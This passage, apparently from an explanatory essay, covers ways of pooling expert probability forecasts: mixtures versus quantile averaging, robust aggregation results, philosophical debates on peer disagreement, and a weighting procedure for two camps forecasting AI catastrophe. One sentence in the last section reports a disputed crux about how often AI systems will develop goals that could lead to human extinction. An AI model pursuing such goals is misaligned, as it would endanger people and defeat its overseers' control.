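*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) uses a graph to describe the difference between a mixture and quantile averaging. Each expert's distribution is a rising curve that shows the probability of landing at or below each value. A mixture averages the heights of the curves at each value, while quantile averaging takes the average of the values at which the curves reach a given height.

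Suppose one economist is certain that growth will be between 2% and 3%, another is certain that it will be between 15% and 16%, and each thinks all rates within their range are equally likely.

| | First economist | Second economist | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being below | 2.1% | 15.1% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 2.5% | 15.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% chance of being above | 2.9% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 9.4% |
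| Chance of growth from 8.5% to 9.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The quantile average assigns 100% probability to a result that both economists consider impossible. It takes the midpoint between their forecasts at every quantile, so the combined distribution is as narrow as either of theirs.

The mixture and the quantile average differ less when the experts' forecasts overlap, but they still differ. If the economists' forecasts are bell curves centred on 2.4% and 15.4%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mixture has two peaks and gives a 6% chance to growth between 7% and 11%. The quantile average is a single bell curve centred on 8.9% and gives the same range a 49% chance. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) found the same pattern for two bell curves with different spreads, and noted that the quantile average's tails seemed generally thinner than either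 expert's. That is a serious fault for anyone worried about heavy tails.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. A narrower forecast is better if it still reflects the real uncertainty. Suppose two laboratories use the same method to estimate the boiling point of a new chemical, and each result is off by a small random amount. Their probability curves have the right width but are shifted, so averaging the quantiles cancels some of the shift, while averaging the probabilities adds the shift to the width.

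However, the record of quantile averages with real experts isn't encouraging. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) examined 49 studies in which experts had given distributions. The quantile averages were the narrowest of the combinations he compared, and this made them less accurate. In 28 of the 49 studies, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average's stated probabilities were accurate. If they were accurate in every study, about two or three rejections would be normal.

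Forecasters can also start with a mixture and then reshape it, much as extremizing adjusts an average probability. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several ways to do this and cites a 2019 observation that most applications still focused on the plain mixture.

A survey that reports the median of everyone's low estimates and the median of everyone's high estimates is combining quantiles, so readers can meet this problem without noticing it. The economists' 80% range for growth under rapid AI progress was combined this way.

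### What no rule can recover

In the past few years, computer scientists have asked how well any rule for combining experts' probabilities can do if the person using it knows nothing about how the experts got their information. They call this robust aggregation and judge a rule by its worst case.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that if nothing is assumed about how two experts' evidence is related, no rule for combining their probabilities has a better worst case than ignoring them and always saying 50%. Error here means extra squared error compared with someone who knows everything the experts know, and the best possible worst case is 0.25. For example, suppose two people each secretly toss a fair coin, and the event is that the coins match. Each knows only their own coin, so each says 50%. Together they know the answer for certain, but a listener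 who hears "50%" twice can't do better than 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25.

A listener who knows nothing about whether the experts' evidence is independent has no useful guarantee when combining their forecasts. If the evidence is known to be independent given the underlying situation, a rule that adds up the experts' log odds with suitable weights has a worst-case extra error of 0.0255. No rule can get below about 0.0234, so the listener loses little by using this simple formula.

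*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these limits by asking the experts more questions. Its main example is a quantity equal to the sum of several independent pieces, each with an expected value of zero. Each expert sees one private piece and one that all the experts see.

Say there are three experts, the shared piece is 3, and the private pieces are 1, −2 and 4. The true total is 6. Each expert adds the two pieces they can see, so their forecasts are 4, 1 and 7, and the average is 4. The listener can't work out the total from these forecasts, because they would be the same if the shared piece were 0 and the total 12, or if the shared piece were 6 and the total 0.

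Now the listener also asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast. The first expert knows the shared piece but nothing about the second expert's private one, so the best prediction is 3. The listener subtracts 3 from each forecast to recover the three private pieces, then adds up all the pieces to get 6, which removes the whole error.

In the general version, where any group of experts may share a piece of information, the listener must ask as many questions as there are experts to use everything they know. If the listener can ask only d questions of n experts, the best worst-case error is 1 − d/n, where 0 means using all the experts' information and 1 means doing no better than someone who asked nobody. With five questions and ten experts, the error is 0.5. The questions can be hard to answer, such as what one expert expects a second to expect of a third, but Frongillo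 and colleagues show how to pay experts so that answering honestly is in their interest.

The method assumes that the experts agree about how all the information fits together and differ only in which parts they have seen, but the two AI groups disagree about how it fits together. Still, the simplest kind of extra question is easy to ask. titotal suggests that researchers ask people on the expert panel for their own probability and then for a prediction about their colleagues, which would supply both answers.

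A long record of past forecasts can help too. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes two experts who judge cases of three equally common types. Both are calibrated, so when either gives an event a 30% chance, it happens 30% of the time.

| Type of case | First expert | Second expert | Average | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
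| C | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

The first expert can't tell type A from type B, and the second can't tell B from C. The second expert tells the listener that A's rate is 10%. Since the first expert's 30% is the average of A's and B's rates, B's rate must be 50%. The first expert gives C's rate directly. Averaging the two experts' forecasts gives the wrong rate for all three types, and B's true rate lies between the forecasts but not halfway. A hospital with years of doctors' judgements on file could work out rates in a similar way, but nobody has such records for transformative technologies.

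### How much weight a peer deserves

Philosophers have a parallel debate about what to do when an "epistemic peer", someone as well informed and capable as you, reaches a different conclusion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which you should give your peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise, he argues, you could conclude that you are the better judge just by noting how often you disagree and assuming that your peer made most of the mistakes.

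In a 2007 example from David Christensen, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. This splits the difference between their probabilities, but he doesn't suggest that they also split the difference between their answers and believe the share is $44.

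Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly says 20%, the other misreads it and says 80%, and under the equal weight view both move to 50%. They would also end up at 50% if the evidence supported 80%, so what it supports no longer makes a difference. *Formulating Theories of Peer Disagreement* (2011) points out that critics like Kelly can accept that a peer's judgement is as good evidence as their own, and deny only that the two judgements are all the evidence there is.

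An obvious problem with Kelly's view is that people who misread the evidence also feel sure they read it correctly. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* adds that ignoring a peer altogether makes sense only if the disagreement is no evidence at all or if it is fine to ignore evidence, and that neither is believable. If that is right, the only open question is how far to move toward the peer's view. Kelly's view matters little to listeners who haven't studied the arguments about AI, because they have no reading of the evidence to defend, but it matters much more to someone who has found a specific mistake in one camp's reasoning.

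Even people who accept equal weight have trouble saying exactly what it requires. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows that simple averaging conflicts with the standard rule for learning from evidence. The example below uses the paper's numbers and adds a story about two robotaxi companies.

| This year in one city | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
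| A and B both launch | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Only A launches | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Only B launches | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Neither launches | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

Suppose the forecasters learn that A has launched before they average their forecasts. The first now gives B a 33% chance and the second gives it 69%, so they average to 51%. If they average first and then learn that A has launched, B's chance is 32.5/55, or 59%. The order changes the result, although it shouldn't. Averaging first also makes a launch by A raise the chance of a launch by B, even though both forecasters thought it would lower it.

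If a listener thinks one of the two forecasters has the right model, the correct answer is 59%. The second forecaster gave A's launch an 80% chance and the first gave it only 30%, so the launch is evidence for the second forecaster's model. The weight on the second forecaster rises from 50% to 73%, and averaging the second's 69% and the first's 33% with weights of 73% and 27% gives 59%. This shift in weight also explains the reversal. The 51% comes from still weighting both forecasters equally after the second has done much better.

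Jehle and Fitelson's remedy is to require only that peers end up close to the average. In this example, "close" has to allow a gap of more than a sixteenth, or about six percentage points. Their approximate rules also require a choice between having peers arrive at the same number and having them move equally far, because both aren't always possible. McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, criticises their argument but accepts an older proof that people who split the difference are prone to inconsistency over time. He adds that in special cases the practice comes close to what the standard rule requires.

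Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, also object that averaging can never make anyone more confident than the most confident person in the group. They quote Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, when clearly it should go up. Likewise, two spectators who are each 80% sure that the same horse won should both become surer when they learn that they agree.

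Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, and propose multiplying the odds as a shortcut that allows for it. They also see the rule as a way to give peers equal weight without averaging, because it treats everyone alike. Under this rule, the doctor ends up 99.9% sure and the spectators 94%. Multiplying odds also gives the same answer whatever order someone meets their peers in, while averaging with them one at a time may not. Someone at 30% who averages with a peer at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but in the opposite order ends at 52.5%.

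*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains why the product works. For opinions about objective chances, taking the product in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. Laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve a dispute between experts. But the simple version assumes separate evidence and a neutral starting point of 50%. The doctors meet the first condition if they did the calculation separately. If both copied the dose from the same misprinted table, their agreement would add nothing.

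### A procedure for two camps

The first step in combining forecasts from two confident camps is to find out what kind of thing they disagree about. If both are measuring the same quantity with imperfect tools, as the climate modellers were in 1979, averaging their estimates is a sensible start.

If experts disagree about values, averaging their forecasts won't settle the disagreement. Two experts may both give a technology a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but one may accept that risk for the sake of cheaper medicine while the other won't. The reader then has to decide which values to act on, or support a fair way to choose, such as a vote.

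The camps often disagree about how the world works. The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of its two groups' dispute to four expectations: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In such cases, it makes sense to give each camp's model a weight and combine their forecasts using those weights.

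It is better to combine whole distributions than single numbers, and to record which camp each distribution came from so that the weights can change as evidence comes in. Suppose a reader gives the worried group and the sceptics equal weight, and then an event occurs by 2030 that the worried group had given a 60% chance and the sceptics 20%. The worried group's weight rises to 75%. If neither group changes its estimate of catastrophe, the pooled probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 15%. If the camps seem to hold separate evidence, the reader can consider moving the pooled figure away from the base rate, but should first ask how much of that evidence is shared.

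The reader should consider the costs of each action last, including whether a partial version would do any good. This step often shows that the exact weights don't matter. In the example of the $50 billion precaution, the reader should buy it if the worried group has more than about a 25% chance of being right, so someone who can't decide between 40% and 70% should buy it either way. The threshold is lower when the stakes are larger. One participant in the sceptical group said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.
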